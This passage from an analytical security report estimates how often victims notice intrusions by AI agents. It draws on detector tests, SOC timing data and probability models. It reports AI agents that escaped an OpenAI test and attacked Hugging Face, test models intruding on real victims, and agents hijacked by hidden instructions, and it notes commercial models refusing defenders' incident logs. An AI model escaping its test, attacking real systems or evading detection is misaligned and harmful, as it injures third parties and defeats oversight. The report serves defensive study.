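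| Detector | Agents caught, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.39–0.91 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 | 0.42–0.92 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.74–1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. Both rules flagged all three twins and one of the package installations. They had to flag the twins, because a rule that looks only at behaviour must give the same answer for two programs that behave identically. Canale and Soulis accept that real agents may differ from real automation in ways that a more detailed rule could use, such as the timing of a model's replies.

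The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper says that the test is too small to rank the detectors. The detector flagged none of the nine harmless workloads, but with so few, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about a third. Its developers had also fixed two faults in it after seeing earlier results on the same test. Even then, it caught two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. It scanned each agent within seconds of its start, whereas a company would run it once an hour. In 40 scans at random moments, it found an intermittently connected agent 15 times.

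These precision figures would not apply to a company, because 12 of the 21 scored programs in the test were agents. If only one program in 100 were an agent, the narrower rule would catch 0.75 agents on average and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 99 programs, so its precision would fall from 69% to less than 2%.

Agent Detector is also meant to find agents used by well-meaning employees. It does not determine whether an agent is hostile, which is what an analyst needs to know about an intruder. It can only detect agents that leave traces on the company's own computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so searching Hugging Face's laptops for connections to AI services could not have found them.

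### One hostile session in ten thousand

Even a detector that could recognise hostile agents would raise mostly false alarms if those agents were rare enough. Suppose the freight company's systems handle 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which belongs to an intruder, and a detector catches 99% of hostile sessions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On an average day, it would flag about one hostile session and about 100 harmless ones (1% of 9,999).

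Overlooking this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of triage research, credits Axelsson with formalising the problem for intrusion detection about two decades ago.

One hostile session a day is a lot. If the company had one every 100 days, the detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each true one. Catching the last 1% of hostile sessions would hardly change the ratio in either case. With one hostile session a day, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the ratio to one false alarm for each true one.

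A 1% chance of being real is unusually high for a SOC alert, though. The survey cites one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, so another 100 would add only about 3%. But it also reports that in many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. If the freight company investigated a random half of its alerts, its chance of finding the hostile session would fall from 99% to about 50%, even if the analysts made no mistakes.

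Better triage removes most false alarms, but it also misses some real attacks. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate alerts, one system recognised 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. At the freight company, it would reduce the 100 false alarms to about 27 and leave a 96% chance of catching the intruder. *SIR-Bench* puts experienced human analysts at 85–90% for real attacks and 70–80% for false alarms, so they would leave 20 to 30 false alarms and an 84–89% chance of catching the intruder.

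Both sets of figures may be optimistic here. In the AI system's test, 475 of the 794 cases were real attacks, so the test gives little idea of how well anyone would do with a queue in which 99 out of 100 alerts are false. An analyst who has correctly dismissed the last 80 alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

### Giving each agent its own identity

Defenders can reduce the false alarms by narrowing the range of normal activity. Suppose the freight company has an agent that handles invoices. The company gives the agent its own account, lets that account read only invoices, and records each task the agent receives. If the account then tries to open the customer database, the database blocks the attempt and triggers an alert. That alert has few innocent explanations, so defenders can act on it without deciding whether the behaviour looks like an AI's.

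Separate accounts for agents also make employees' accounts easier to judge. If the company's own agents never work under an employee's name, a burst of machine-speed activity on the sales laptop needs explaining. Fishbein also suggests running AI tools in isolated environments, partly because this separates their behaviour from the user's. Both measures depend on staff following the rules, but in a 2025 global survey cited by Canale and Soulis, 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. A tool that finds unauthorised agents can therefore help expose intruders indirectly, by removing one innocent explanation for machine-speed activity.

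Software companies have begun to sell what this approach needs. Microsoft offers agent identities with a named sponsor and access that expires. Its monitoring service learns what each agent normally does, then flags the agent if it tries to reach unfamiliar resources, signs in unusually often or attempts something it has no permission to do. Microsoft's description of these checks gives no accuracy figures, so the base-rate calculation can't be applied to them. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber welcomes the agent identities because they let defenders audit agents separately from people and ordinary programs.

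Most companies seem unable to clearly distinguish AI agents from humans. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, in which 68% said their organisations could not make this distinction. 43% said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, 31% said they let agents work under a person's identity, and 74% said agents often got more access than they needed. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

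OpenAI had a similar problem in its research network. Many jobs shared an Artifactory credential by design, so a login with it did not show which agent was responsible. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs after the compromise in early July. Separate credentials might have made the agents responsible easier to trace, though they would not necessarily have prevented the escape on 8 July.

Some evidence links narrow permissions to fewer problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes a survey in which 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI had experienced an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that gave AI only the access it needed. Teleport, another company that sells access controls, surveyed 205 security chiefs and architects, according to Zhu (2026) in *Your AI Agents Are Over-Privileged. Here's the Data*.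 Companies that restrict their agents carefully are probably careful about other things too, so the permissions may explain only part of the difference. The survey also counted incidents, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone would notice an intruder sooner.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that an attacker has hijacked, for example with instructions hidden in a document, and that then change their own saved memory, instructions or settings. Such an agent keeps its identity and uses permissions it is supposed to have. In 21 pairs of hijacked and clean runs, the monitoring software could always trace a change to the agent that made it. This worked equally well in both kinds of run, so knowing which agent had acted did not show whether the action was hostile.

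Chen and colleagues also tried several detectors on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs. One detector, which looked for unfamiliar sequences of operations, caught all 55 attacks but also flagged 58 of the ordinary runs. Another, based on fixed rules, caught 43 attacks and flagged 21 ordinary runs. The most relevant comparison for the freight company is between a single baseline for all kinds of work, which flagged 10 of the 60 ordinary runs, and separate baselines for each kind, which flagged seven. Both versions could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. The single baseline caught 19 of these, and the separate baselines caught 20. The 60 ordinary runs came from only 20 different scenarios, so the difference of three flagged runs could easily be chance.

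These attacks are a hard test of the identity remedy because the study deliberately excludes hijacked agents that try anything they lack permission to do. An invoice agent that tried to open the customer database would be much easier to catch than one that altered its own notes about invoices.

A record of an agent's task might help defenders detect misuse of permissions the agent has been given. OpenAI's responders knew which agents were behind the port sweep of 27 June, but had to judge whether it was acceptable. If the test's records had listed the systems its agents were allowed to attack, the responders could have checked the sweep against the list. Chen and colleagues suggest giving detectors this kind of context, including the agent's current task, but did not test it. In their experiment, separate baselines cut false positives by 30%, but the freight company would need a 99% cut to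 get down to one false alarm for each true one.

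## Would the alarm come soon enough?

At the freight company, the intruder logs in to the customer database at ten past three on Sunday morning and has stolen the records by four. If a rule catches the login and raises an alert immediately, the defenders have 50 minutes to read it, work out what it means and lock the account. An alert at noon on Saturday that the sales laptop was trying to reach forty unfamiliar machines would have given them 16 hours. The defenders can prevent the theft if they need less time to respond than the intruder needs to go from triggering the first useful alert to stealing the records.

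### The attacker's clock

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their first move to another system in it. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. An August release from CrowdStrike (2026) describes a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

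The time between a break-in and the hand-off of access to a second criminal group has fallen much further. Some groups specialise in breaking in and leave the second group to steal data or run ransomware. Mandiant found that the median time to hand-off was more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025.

The time between the first group getting in and the second group arriving fell from eight hours to 22 seconds because the first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in. The second group then has its tools in place as soon as it connects, but it may still need hours or days to find anything worth stealing. The 22-second figure also describes a minority of cases, since an earlier compromise was the way in for only 10% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data, though for 30% of ransomware operations. Still, defenders used to have most of a working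 day after a routine malware alert before the more dangerous group arrived, and Mandiant now advises treating such alerts as a sign that a second intrusion is about to begin.

One of an attacker's most important moves is to go after Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and logins on most Windows networks. Sophos found that attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to do this, 70% faster than a year earlier. Over the same year, defenders took 16% longer to detect the attempt.

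### Are agents always faster?

The known agent intrusions vary widely in length. An agent-led intrusion in May 2026 took less than an hour, according to Sysdig's account as retold by ZeroHunt, a security vendor's blog. The July campaign against Hugging Face lasted four and a half days, about two and a half of them inside the company's systems, according to SecureLayer7, which worked from Hugging Face's timeline.

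An agent usually takes each step faster than a person, but it may take many more steps. Suppose a skilled person needs 20 actions to reach a database and spends five minutes on each, for a total of an hour and 40 minutes. An agent that needs 1,000 actions at ten seconds each will take nearly three hours. Running ten agents at once could cut this to under 20 minutes, but only if they divide the work well, and the agents at Hugging Face often repeated work.

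The agents at Hugging Face also had to find out whether the company had the test answers and, if so, where they were. An agent that already knows which database it wants, and has the password, could finish much sooner. The four and a half days at Hugging Face are therefore weak evidence that future agents will be slow.

Agents remove the pauses that defenders could once hope for. SANS points out that an attacker that never stops to deliberate does not pause between phases or tire of failed attempts, although most response plans assume it will. A human intruder who gets administrator rights at six in the evening might go to bed and steal the data the next day, while an agent will probably start stealing it straight away.

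### Why ten hours does not mean a 2% chance

Unit 42's AI-assisted intrusion took just under ten hours, while Mandiant's median dwell time is 14 days. We can combine the two figures into a rough estimate if we assume that defenders are equally likely to discover a hidden intruder in any hour, however long it has been inside. Half of the remaining intruders would then be discovered every 14 days, or 336 hours, and the share discovered within *t* hours would be 1 − 2^(−*t*/336). That is about 2% for ten hours and about 0.1% for a 29-minute breakout.

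Mandiant's own data shows that the assumption is wrong:

| Time from entry to discovery | Share if discovery came at a constant rate | Share in Mandiant's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Within a week | 29% | 42% |
| Within a month | 77% | 62% |
| More than six months | about 0.01% | nearly 12% |

In practice, some intruders are discovered sooner than the formula predicts and others far later, as one would expect from a mix of noisy criminals and quiet spies whose hourly chances of discovery differ.

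Discovery also depends more on what an intruder does than on how many hours have passed. In Sophos's cases, discovery typically came within two hours of the data theft. An intruder who steals data sooner will probably be discovered sooner.

Suppose an intrusion takes 40 actions, and each has an independent 3% chance of raising an alert that somebody investigates. The chance of at least one such alert is 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%, whether the intrusion lasts two weeks or ten hours. But a faster intrusion leaves defenders less time to respond. If the alert comes halfway through, they have a week in the slow case and five hours in the fast one.

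A noisy agent's chance of being discovered within ten hours could be much higher than 2%, and the chance could be lower for an agent that uses a single valid password and leaves, so the 2% is not a forecast for agents. Even the discoveries that the formula counts may come too late to help, because Mandiant's median includes victims who learned of the intrusion from a ransom note.

### The defender's clock

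Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, reports a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts. It gives these times:

| Stage | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| An alert waits for an analyst | 23 minutes | 55 minutes |
| The analyst investigates it thoroughly | about 45 minutes | about 75 minutes |

Adding the medians gives a rough total of 68 minutes. At the freight company, the analyst would finish 18 minutes after the theft, at 4:18. By the averages, nobody would even open the alert until 4:05.

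These are estimates from people who answered a vendor's survey, not measurements from their systems. They cover alerts of every kind, and a good SOC will pick up a serious one first. An analyst can also lock an account long before finishing a thorough investigation. In the intrusion that took less than an hour, an alert in the first ten minutes would still have left time to act after a 23-minute wait. ZeroHunt therefore goes too far when it argues that any defence that needed a person to triage an alert was too slow for that intrusion. However, the average organisation in Kohgadai's survey never investigated 28% of its alerts.

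Many alerts wait because there are too few people to read them. The median organisation in Kohgadai receives about 100 alerts a day. At 45 minutes each, these would take 75 hours and need more than nine analysts working eight-hour shifts. Fuchs similarly calculates that a company with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts, working without breaks, to give each alert ten minutes.

Covering nights leaves fewer people on each shift. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, but that the most common size for a fully staffed team is two to ten people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. A team of ten could average about two people on duty, before accounting for leave.

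Many companies therefore pay an outside firm to watch at night. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) describes firms that cover off-hours or do the first round of triage and pass serious cases to the company's own staff. Somebody is then awake, but the arrangement can add a step. At ten past three, the freight company's contractor may have to wake an employee to ask what the backup account is for.

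Criminals seem to take advantage of this. In Sophos's cases, 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts happened outside business hours. But 70% of all hours fall outside a working week of 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, so data thieves were only a little more active out of hours than they would be if their timing were random. The start times of attacks are better evidence. In 321 cases since 2023, 37% of attacks began between 11pm and 3am, more than twice the 17% that an even spread would give.

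Any intrusion that runs for more than a day without stopping will include a night, so an agent can be active at night without planning to. The agents at Hugging Face reached its live systems on a Saturday, with no sign that they had picked the day.

### How much time AI saves

According to Kohgadai, 40% of the organisations surveyed use AI in their SOC, and it cuts their investigation times by about a third on average. At the freight company, that would shorten the investigation from 45 minutes to 30 and the total to 53 minutes, which is still three minutes too long. The company would gain more if the AI started on every alert immediately. Without the 23-minute wait, the investigation would finish at 3:40.

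A quick investigation saves little time if the person who has to approve the response is asleep. Among the AI users in the survey, 44% let the AI recommend actions but have a person carry them out, and another 13% limit it to triage. They have good reason to be cautious, because only 30% of users said that the AI's verdicts matched those of an experienced analyst at least nine times in ten.

Companies can set different levels of autonomy for different actions. If software locks the backup account by mistake at three in the morning, the freight company might miss one night's backup, whereas shutting down the customer database could stop deliveries. Software can reasonably lock the backup account without asking. It can also act at once when someone uses a decoy password. SANS recommends decoys partly because they slow an autonomous attacker down. An agent that spends an hour exploring a fake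 server gives the defenders another hour, unless it is also attacking the real one.

In *ProvAgent*, Yan, An and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly AI agents could investigate a day's alerts. Their system starts with records of which programs opened which files and contacted which addresses. A statistical model learns how each kind of program normally behaves and flags mismatches, such as a web server that behaves like a file-search tool. Language-model agents then divide up the investigation. One compares flagged items with harmless ones, and another follows the flagged items' links to other programs and files. A third tries to reconstruct the whole attack and sends the others to look for missing steps.

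The agents took about 15 minutes on average to work through a day's alerts. Across five attacks with 49 known traces, the statistical model alone found 14. The agents' investigation raised the total to 33 when they ran on the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 40 when they ran on GPT-5.2. The cheapest run cost six cents per day of logs, while GPT-5.2 cost about three dollars per day on the only set of logs for which the paper gives its price.

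These results are promising for reconstructing an attack, but they don't show that Yan and colleagues' system would raise an alarm in time. The system treats each day's alerts as a separate case. If the freight company ran it at midnight, the 3:10 a.m. alert would wait nearly 21 hours for its 15-minute investigation. An intrusion lasting several days would also appear as several unrelated ones.

The initial screening was weak as well. On one set of logs, the statistical model flagged 19 of 72 malicious items along with 1,941 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its flags were correct. It still did better than some rivals, including one that found 61 malicious items but flagged more than 250,000 harmless ones. The agents had to look up examples of normal behaviour to cope with false positives. Without those examples, they kept mistaking oddities for attacks and never finished the investigation.

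The attacks came from exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and those in the investigation test date from April 2018. DARPA has published descriptions of them, which may have been in the language models' training data. The system also needs an initial period with no intruder in the network, because otherwise it may learn to treat the intruder's activity as normal.

The 2026 Crowley survey, with 444 respondents, found that 79% of their SOCs used AI tools but only 36% had made the tools part of a defined workflow. Crowley's main worry is "an analyst who trusts" a bad tool. If a wrong verdict leads the analyst to close the alert, getting it in 30 seconds is worse than waiting 30 minutes for a correct one.

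### When commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to reconstruct the July attack by sending its logs to leading AI models through commercial services. The logs contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company has not named the providers.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. Running the model on its own computers also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. GLM-5.2 completed the log analysis within hours.

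Hugging Face had already detected the attack when it began this analysis, so the refusals did not delay the alarm. They may have delayed its understanding of what the agents had taken, though the company does not say by how long. Such a delay can be dangerous, because until a company knows which passwords an intruder has stolen, it may leave one in use that lets the intruder back in.

The episode quickly became part of a political argument. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, or providers that flag their accounts, during an incident. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the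 problem he described was real. The company was more restrained in its statement, saying that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

Delangue also told Forlini that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans who launched it got involved, and that this showed how important speed would be. The next day, OpenAI revealed that the agents had escaped from one of its tests. No human attackers were waiting to take over, so the case is weaker evidence for the value of a fast response than Delangue thought.

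Providers need to check who is asking before they accept malicious code, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an attack, just as the attackers in the government case said they were doing an authorised test. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026). TechRadar says the programme gives vetted teams fuller use of OpenAI's models. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model.

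Vetting helps most if a company applies before it needs the access. SANS advises companies to test a capable open-weight model in advance, and argues that "an exception process is not a fallback". Hugging Face already had the hardware and staff to run such a model at short notice. The freight company probably has neither, but its security contractor could keep a model ready. Either could also test a commercial model before an incident by giving it the logs from an old red-team exercise and seeing whether it refuses.

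## How often would an agent intrusion go unseen?

A fast response helps only if somebody notices the intruder. Nobody has measured how often victims notice AI agents, so any estimate has to combine related measurements with judgement. Keeping the two separate lets a reader who disagrees with a judgement change it and redo the arithmetic.

### Why the simple calculation fails

Intrusions can go unseen more often than the alert rate for single actions would suggest. Simulated attacks on live defences raise an alert for about 14% of actions. If each action had an independent 14% chance of raising an alert, an agent taking 20 actions would raise at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.86²⁰). CISA's red teams surely took far more than 20 actions at each of the three large organisations they spent months attacking, yet no SOC found them without help.

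The calculation is wrong because it treats the actions as independent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that multiplying each defensive layer's chance of missing an attack gives the chance that they all miss it only if the layers fail independently. An intruder's actions can also go unseen together, because a database keeps no logs or one change breaks several detection rules.

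An intruder can also cause a shared failure by interfering with a machine's record of typed commands, which can hide later commands too. SecurityBrief reports that defences in Picus's 2026 simulations blocked only 1% of attempts to do this. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) recommends sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alert if they unexpectedly stop.

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) uses a dependence factor, *f*, to account for weaknesses shared by layers of defence. The same formula works for a series of actions. After each miss, *f* multiplies the chance of missing the next action. If the chance of missing the first action is 0.86, the chance of no alert in 20 actions is 0.86 × (0.86*f*)¹⁹.

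| Dependence factor | Chance of missing the next action after a miss | Chance of at least one alert in 20 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (independent) | 86% | 95% |
| 1.10 | 95% | 70% |
| 1.15 | 99% | 30% |

In every row, the average action has a 14% chance of raising an alert. But with a factor of 1.15, a few intrusions set off alerts constantly and the rest hardly ever do. Picus could estimate the real factor from its own records by counting how many complete attacks raised no alert.

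The same assumption makes another model too optimistic. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models attackers that learn from their failures. In its example, a company has 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. An attacker fails about 285 times before getting in, so its chance of staying undetected is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about one in two million. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that at least one gets in undetected is below 5%. Doubling the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

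Mittelsteadt and colleagues use this model to argue that modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. But if there is a 1% chance that the company's monitoring has failed completely, the chance of an unseen success can't fall much below 1%, however good the monitoring is when it works. Improving detection is still worthwhile, but finding monitoring that has failed unnoticed may be worth more than doubling the detection rate elsewhere.

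Even if the 95% figure is correct, it is only the chance of an alert. The federal agency and OpenAI both had alerts but did not stop the intruder.

### Following a whole intrusion

A better method is to ask, at each link in the chain from record to response, whether the whole intrusion gets through. The estimate needs six inputs:

- ***r***: the chance that at least one revealing action leaves a record.
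- ***a***: the chance that those records raise at least one alert.
- ***i***: the chance that someone investigates at least one of those alerts.
- ***c***: the chance that an investigator recognises an intrusion.
- ***s***: the chance that, if the alerts fail, staff find the intruder some other way, such as through an outage or a routine search.
- ***t***: the chance that, if the alerts work, staff recognise the intrusion before the agent reaches its goal.

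The chance that the alerts lead to a discovery is

*D* = *r* × *a* × *i* × *c*

and the two results are

Victim never notices = (1 − *D*) × (1 − *s*)

Victim does not notice before the goal = 1 − *D* × *t*

Each link's probability is conditional on the earlier links holding, so multiplying them does not require independence. A database without logs lowers *r* once, rather than counting as twenty separate failures. The second result assumes that discoveries made without an alert come too late. A company counts as never noticing if it learns of the intrusion only from an outsider or a ransom note.

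Measurements exist for something close to most of these inputs, but not for the inputs themselves.

| Input | Nearest measurement | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 58% of simulated actions leave a log | Whether a whole intrusion can miss the logs |
| Alert | 14% of simulated actions raise an alert | How strongly the misses go together |
| Investigation | The average company investigates 72% of its alerts | Whether it picks the ones that matter |
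| Recognition | Experienced analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks in a test | How they do when nearly every alert is false |
| Other discovery | None | How often outages and searches expose an intruder |
| Timing | A typical alert takes 68 minutes to reach an analyst and investigate | When the first useful alert comes, and how long the agent needs |

Every value in the next table is therefore a judgement. Each cell gives a low, middle and high value, where low means the defenders do badly.

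| Input | Well-monitored company, noisy agent | Small firm, little monitoring | Patient agent, no EDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record (*r*) | 90 / 95 / 99% | 30 / 60 / 85% | 20 / 50 / 80% |
| Alert (*a*) | 80 / 95 / 99% | 20 / 50 / 80% | 10 / 30 / 60% |
| Investigation (*i*) | 50 / 80 / 95% | 10 / 30 / 60% | 40 / 70 / 90% |
| Recognition (*c*) | 50 / 80 / 90% | 30 / 50 / 70% | 40 / 60 / 80% |
| Other discovery (*s*) | 5 / 20 / 40% | 2 / 10 / 25% | 5 / 15 / 35% |
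| Timing (*t*) | 10 / 30 / 60% | 5 / 20 / 50% | 20 / 40 / 70% |

The well-monitored company has EDR, a SIEM and a 24-hour SOC, and the agent makes thousands of attempts, as the agents at Hugging Face did. With so many attempts, some will almost certainly leave a record and raise an alert, so the main uncertainty is how people respond to the alerts.

The small firm has basic security software and an IT contractor who visits once a week. The agent does not hide, and the software may well flag something, but there is a good chance that nobody reads the warning.

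The patient agent is inside a large company with a SOC, but it uses valid passwords and stays on machines such as routers and hypervisors, so few of its actions reach the SIEM. An alert that does appear has a fair chance of getting attention, and routine searches have more chances to find the agent the longer it stays. The BRICKSTORM spies are the closest human example.

In the middle case for the well-monitored company, *D* is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 58%. The chance that the company never notices is 42% × 80%, or about 34%. The chance that it does not notice before the agent reaches its goal is 1 − (0.58 × 0.30), or about 83%. The same arithmetic gives the other results:

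| Setting | Result | Low case | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-monitored company, noisy agent | Never notices | 78% | 34% | 10% |
| | Does not notice before the goal | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| Small firm, little monitoring | Never notices | 98% | 86% | 54% |
| | Does not notice before the goal | over 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Patient agent, no EDR | Never notices | 95% | 80% | 43% |
| | Does not notice before the goal | over 99% | 97% | 76% |

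On these judgements, a well-monitored company will probably notice a noisy agent, but probably too late. A small firm will probably never notice one.

Lohn's 2019 paper helps to explain why the timing values are low. In his simple model, defenders who rely on slowing an intruder down need enough barriers that passing them all takes longer than finding and removing the intruder. If the defenders need 68 minutes and the intruder takes ten minutes per barrier, seven barriers are enough. If an agent takes one minute per barrier, the defenders need 69.

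The low and high cases set every input to the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower than the table's, but it is hard to say by how much. If the five inputs to the first result varied independently, and each had a one-in-ten chance of being as bad as its low value, all five would be that bad only once in 100,000 times. But a company that neglects its logs probably neglects its alerts as well, so assuming independence would repeat the mistake in the simple calculation.

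### Do the known cases agree?

The most useful known cases are those that would have been discovered even if the victim had missed them. The intrusions by Anthropic's models are such cases, because Anthropic found them in its own transcripts. At least two of the first three victims had not noticed the intrusions, and the evidence on the third is unclear.

Hugging Face arguably qualifies too. It noticed the attack, but OpenAI later found Hugging Face's credentials among the files its agents had stolen, so the attack would probably have come to light anyway.

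None of the three victims noticed the intrusion, which is compatible with a noticing rate of up to 71%, the upper limit of an exact 95% interval. At that rate, three victims in a row would miss their intrusions only about 2.5% of the time (0.29³), which is the chance of error the interval allows at each end.

| Victims counted | Noticed | 95% interval for the noticing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude victims | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |
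| Three Claude victims | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| Hugging Face and two Claude victims | 1 of 3 | 1–91% |
| Hugging Face and three Claude victims | 1 of 4 | 1–81% |

These cases barely constrain the estimate. If the Claude victims were small firms with little monitoring, defenders would miss three intrusions in a row about 64% of the time in the middle case and 15% in the high case. The intervals also assume that the victims are independent and representative, but all the Claude intrusions came from Irregular's tests, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals suggest.

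CISA's exercises are the closest match for the patient agent, although the attackers were human. Defenders would miss three intrusions in a row about half the time in the middle case, but only 8% of the time in the high case. CISA almost certainly did not pick the exercises at random, so the three misses are not good evidence against the high case.

Mandiant's clients found the intruder themselves in 52% of discovered cases. In the middle case for the well-monitored company, the victim notices 66% of the time. An agent that makes thousands of attempts could plausibly be noticed more often than the intruders in Mandiant's cases, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Mandiant's data omit many of the quickest discoveries and all the intrusions that nobody found.

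Laboratories could improve the sample by asking more victims whether they noticed. In ten of the 122 runs of the test behind its July incident, AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. If those actions had 19 separate targets and five had noticed, the interval would run from 9% to 51%. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another accident, in which a model attacked a real website because it had the same address as a fictional target. Laboratories could ask that website's owner too. They would need answers from nearly 100 victims to reduce the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way.

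### Estimating what nobody saw

Capture–recapture is a statistical method that uses the overlap between two independent searches to estimate how many cases nobody has found. Biologists developed it for counting animals, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. Someone catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later, they catch 62 and find that six have marks. If about six in 62 of all the frogs in the pond are marked, the pond holds about 41 × 62 ÷ 6, or 424 frogs. Geer prefers a version that corrects for small samples, which gives 377.

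For agent intrusions, one list could be the intrusions that victims found themselves, and the other could be the ones that model providers found in their own records. Suppose victims found 30, providers found 40, and 12 were on both lists. The estimated total would be 30 × 40 ÷ 12, or 100. The two lists together contain 58 separate intrusions, so an estimated 42 would be on neither. Victims noticed 12 of the providers' 40, which gives an estimated noticing rate of 30%.

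Breach reports that name only the first party to notice an intrusion can't provide this overlap. Mandiant puts each intrusion in only one category, so the recorded overlap is always zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Some of the victims that heard from an outsider might have found the intruder themselves a day later, but the warning made it impossible to know.

A provider should warn the victim immediately rather than wait to see whether the victim notices. It can ask at the same time whether anyone there had already seen the intruder, as Anthropic apparently did. This would leave out victims who were about to notice, but it would give a count of the intrusions that both the provider and the victim detected.

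The two searches also have to be independent, a condition that the National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* includes in its basic description of the method. Independence is doubtful here, because noisy intrusions are easier for both victims and providers to find. Suppose victims and providers each find half of 100 noisy intrusions and a tenth of 100 quiet ones. Each list would have 60 intrusions, and about 26 would be on both. The formula would estimate 138 intrusions when there were really 200, and most of the missing ones would be quiet.

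Geer passes on a partial remedy from software engineering: group cases that are about equally hard to find, and estimate each group's size separately. In the example, this would give the correct total of 200. But the overlap among the quiet intrusions would be only one. If chance made it two, the estimate for that group would fall from 100 to 50.

In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (2025), Meurs, Junger and colleagues used capture–recapture to estimate the number of ransomware attacks in the Netherlands from 2019 to 2022. They matched victims' names across police reports, one incident-response company's cases and the websites where gangs publish stolen data. These three sources contained 57 of an estimated 138 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees, or about 41%, and 332 of an estimated 2,705 attacks on companies with up to 50 employees. The interval for the number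 of attacks on small companies missing from all three sources ran from about 1,300 to 7,100, and the researchers judged that estimate unreliable.

With three lists, they could allow for some dependence between pairs of lists. When they also allowed for dependence between police reports and the gangs' websites, their estimate of unlisted attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. They attributed the increase to unstable data on small firms, because the estimate returned to 81 when they left those firms out. Even with hundreds of cases, then, the estimate can depend heavily on which lists are assumed to be independent.

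The study also doesn't measure how often attacks go unnoticed. Nearly every ransomware victim knows about the attack, so an unlisted case is usually one that the victim kept quiet about. But if an agent copies a database and leaves, the intrusion may be missing from every list because the victim never knew about it.

### What have experts predicted?

There seems to be no published forecast of how often victims will notice AI agents. The closest is probably *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much AI increases the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. It divides each attack into steps from MITRE's catalogue and estimates the attackers' chance of success. For one kind of attack, nine security experts gave estimates twice, discussing their disagreements in between. Language models playing the part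 of experts also made estimates, which let the researchers cover all nine kinds of attack.

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of the time increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It helped most with getting in, running code and causing harm, and less with the other eleven categories of step, including avoiding detection. If that were still true, agents would be more successful than unaided attackers without being much harder to notice. But the estimates depend on 2025 benchmark scores, and the researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

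Mittelsteadt and colleagues are more worried and expect "a significant detection gap" between agents and conventional attacks, because agents can vary their behaviour. That phrase could describe a gap of five percentage points or fifty. If varied behaviour halved the alert input for the well-monitored company, from 95% to 47.5%, the chance that the company never notices the intrusion would rise from 34% to 57% in the middle case. For readers who share their view, 57% is the better starting point.

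### Which input moves the answer most?

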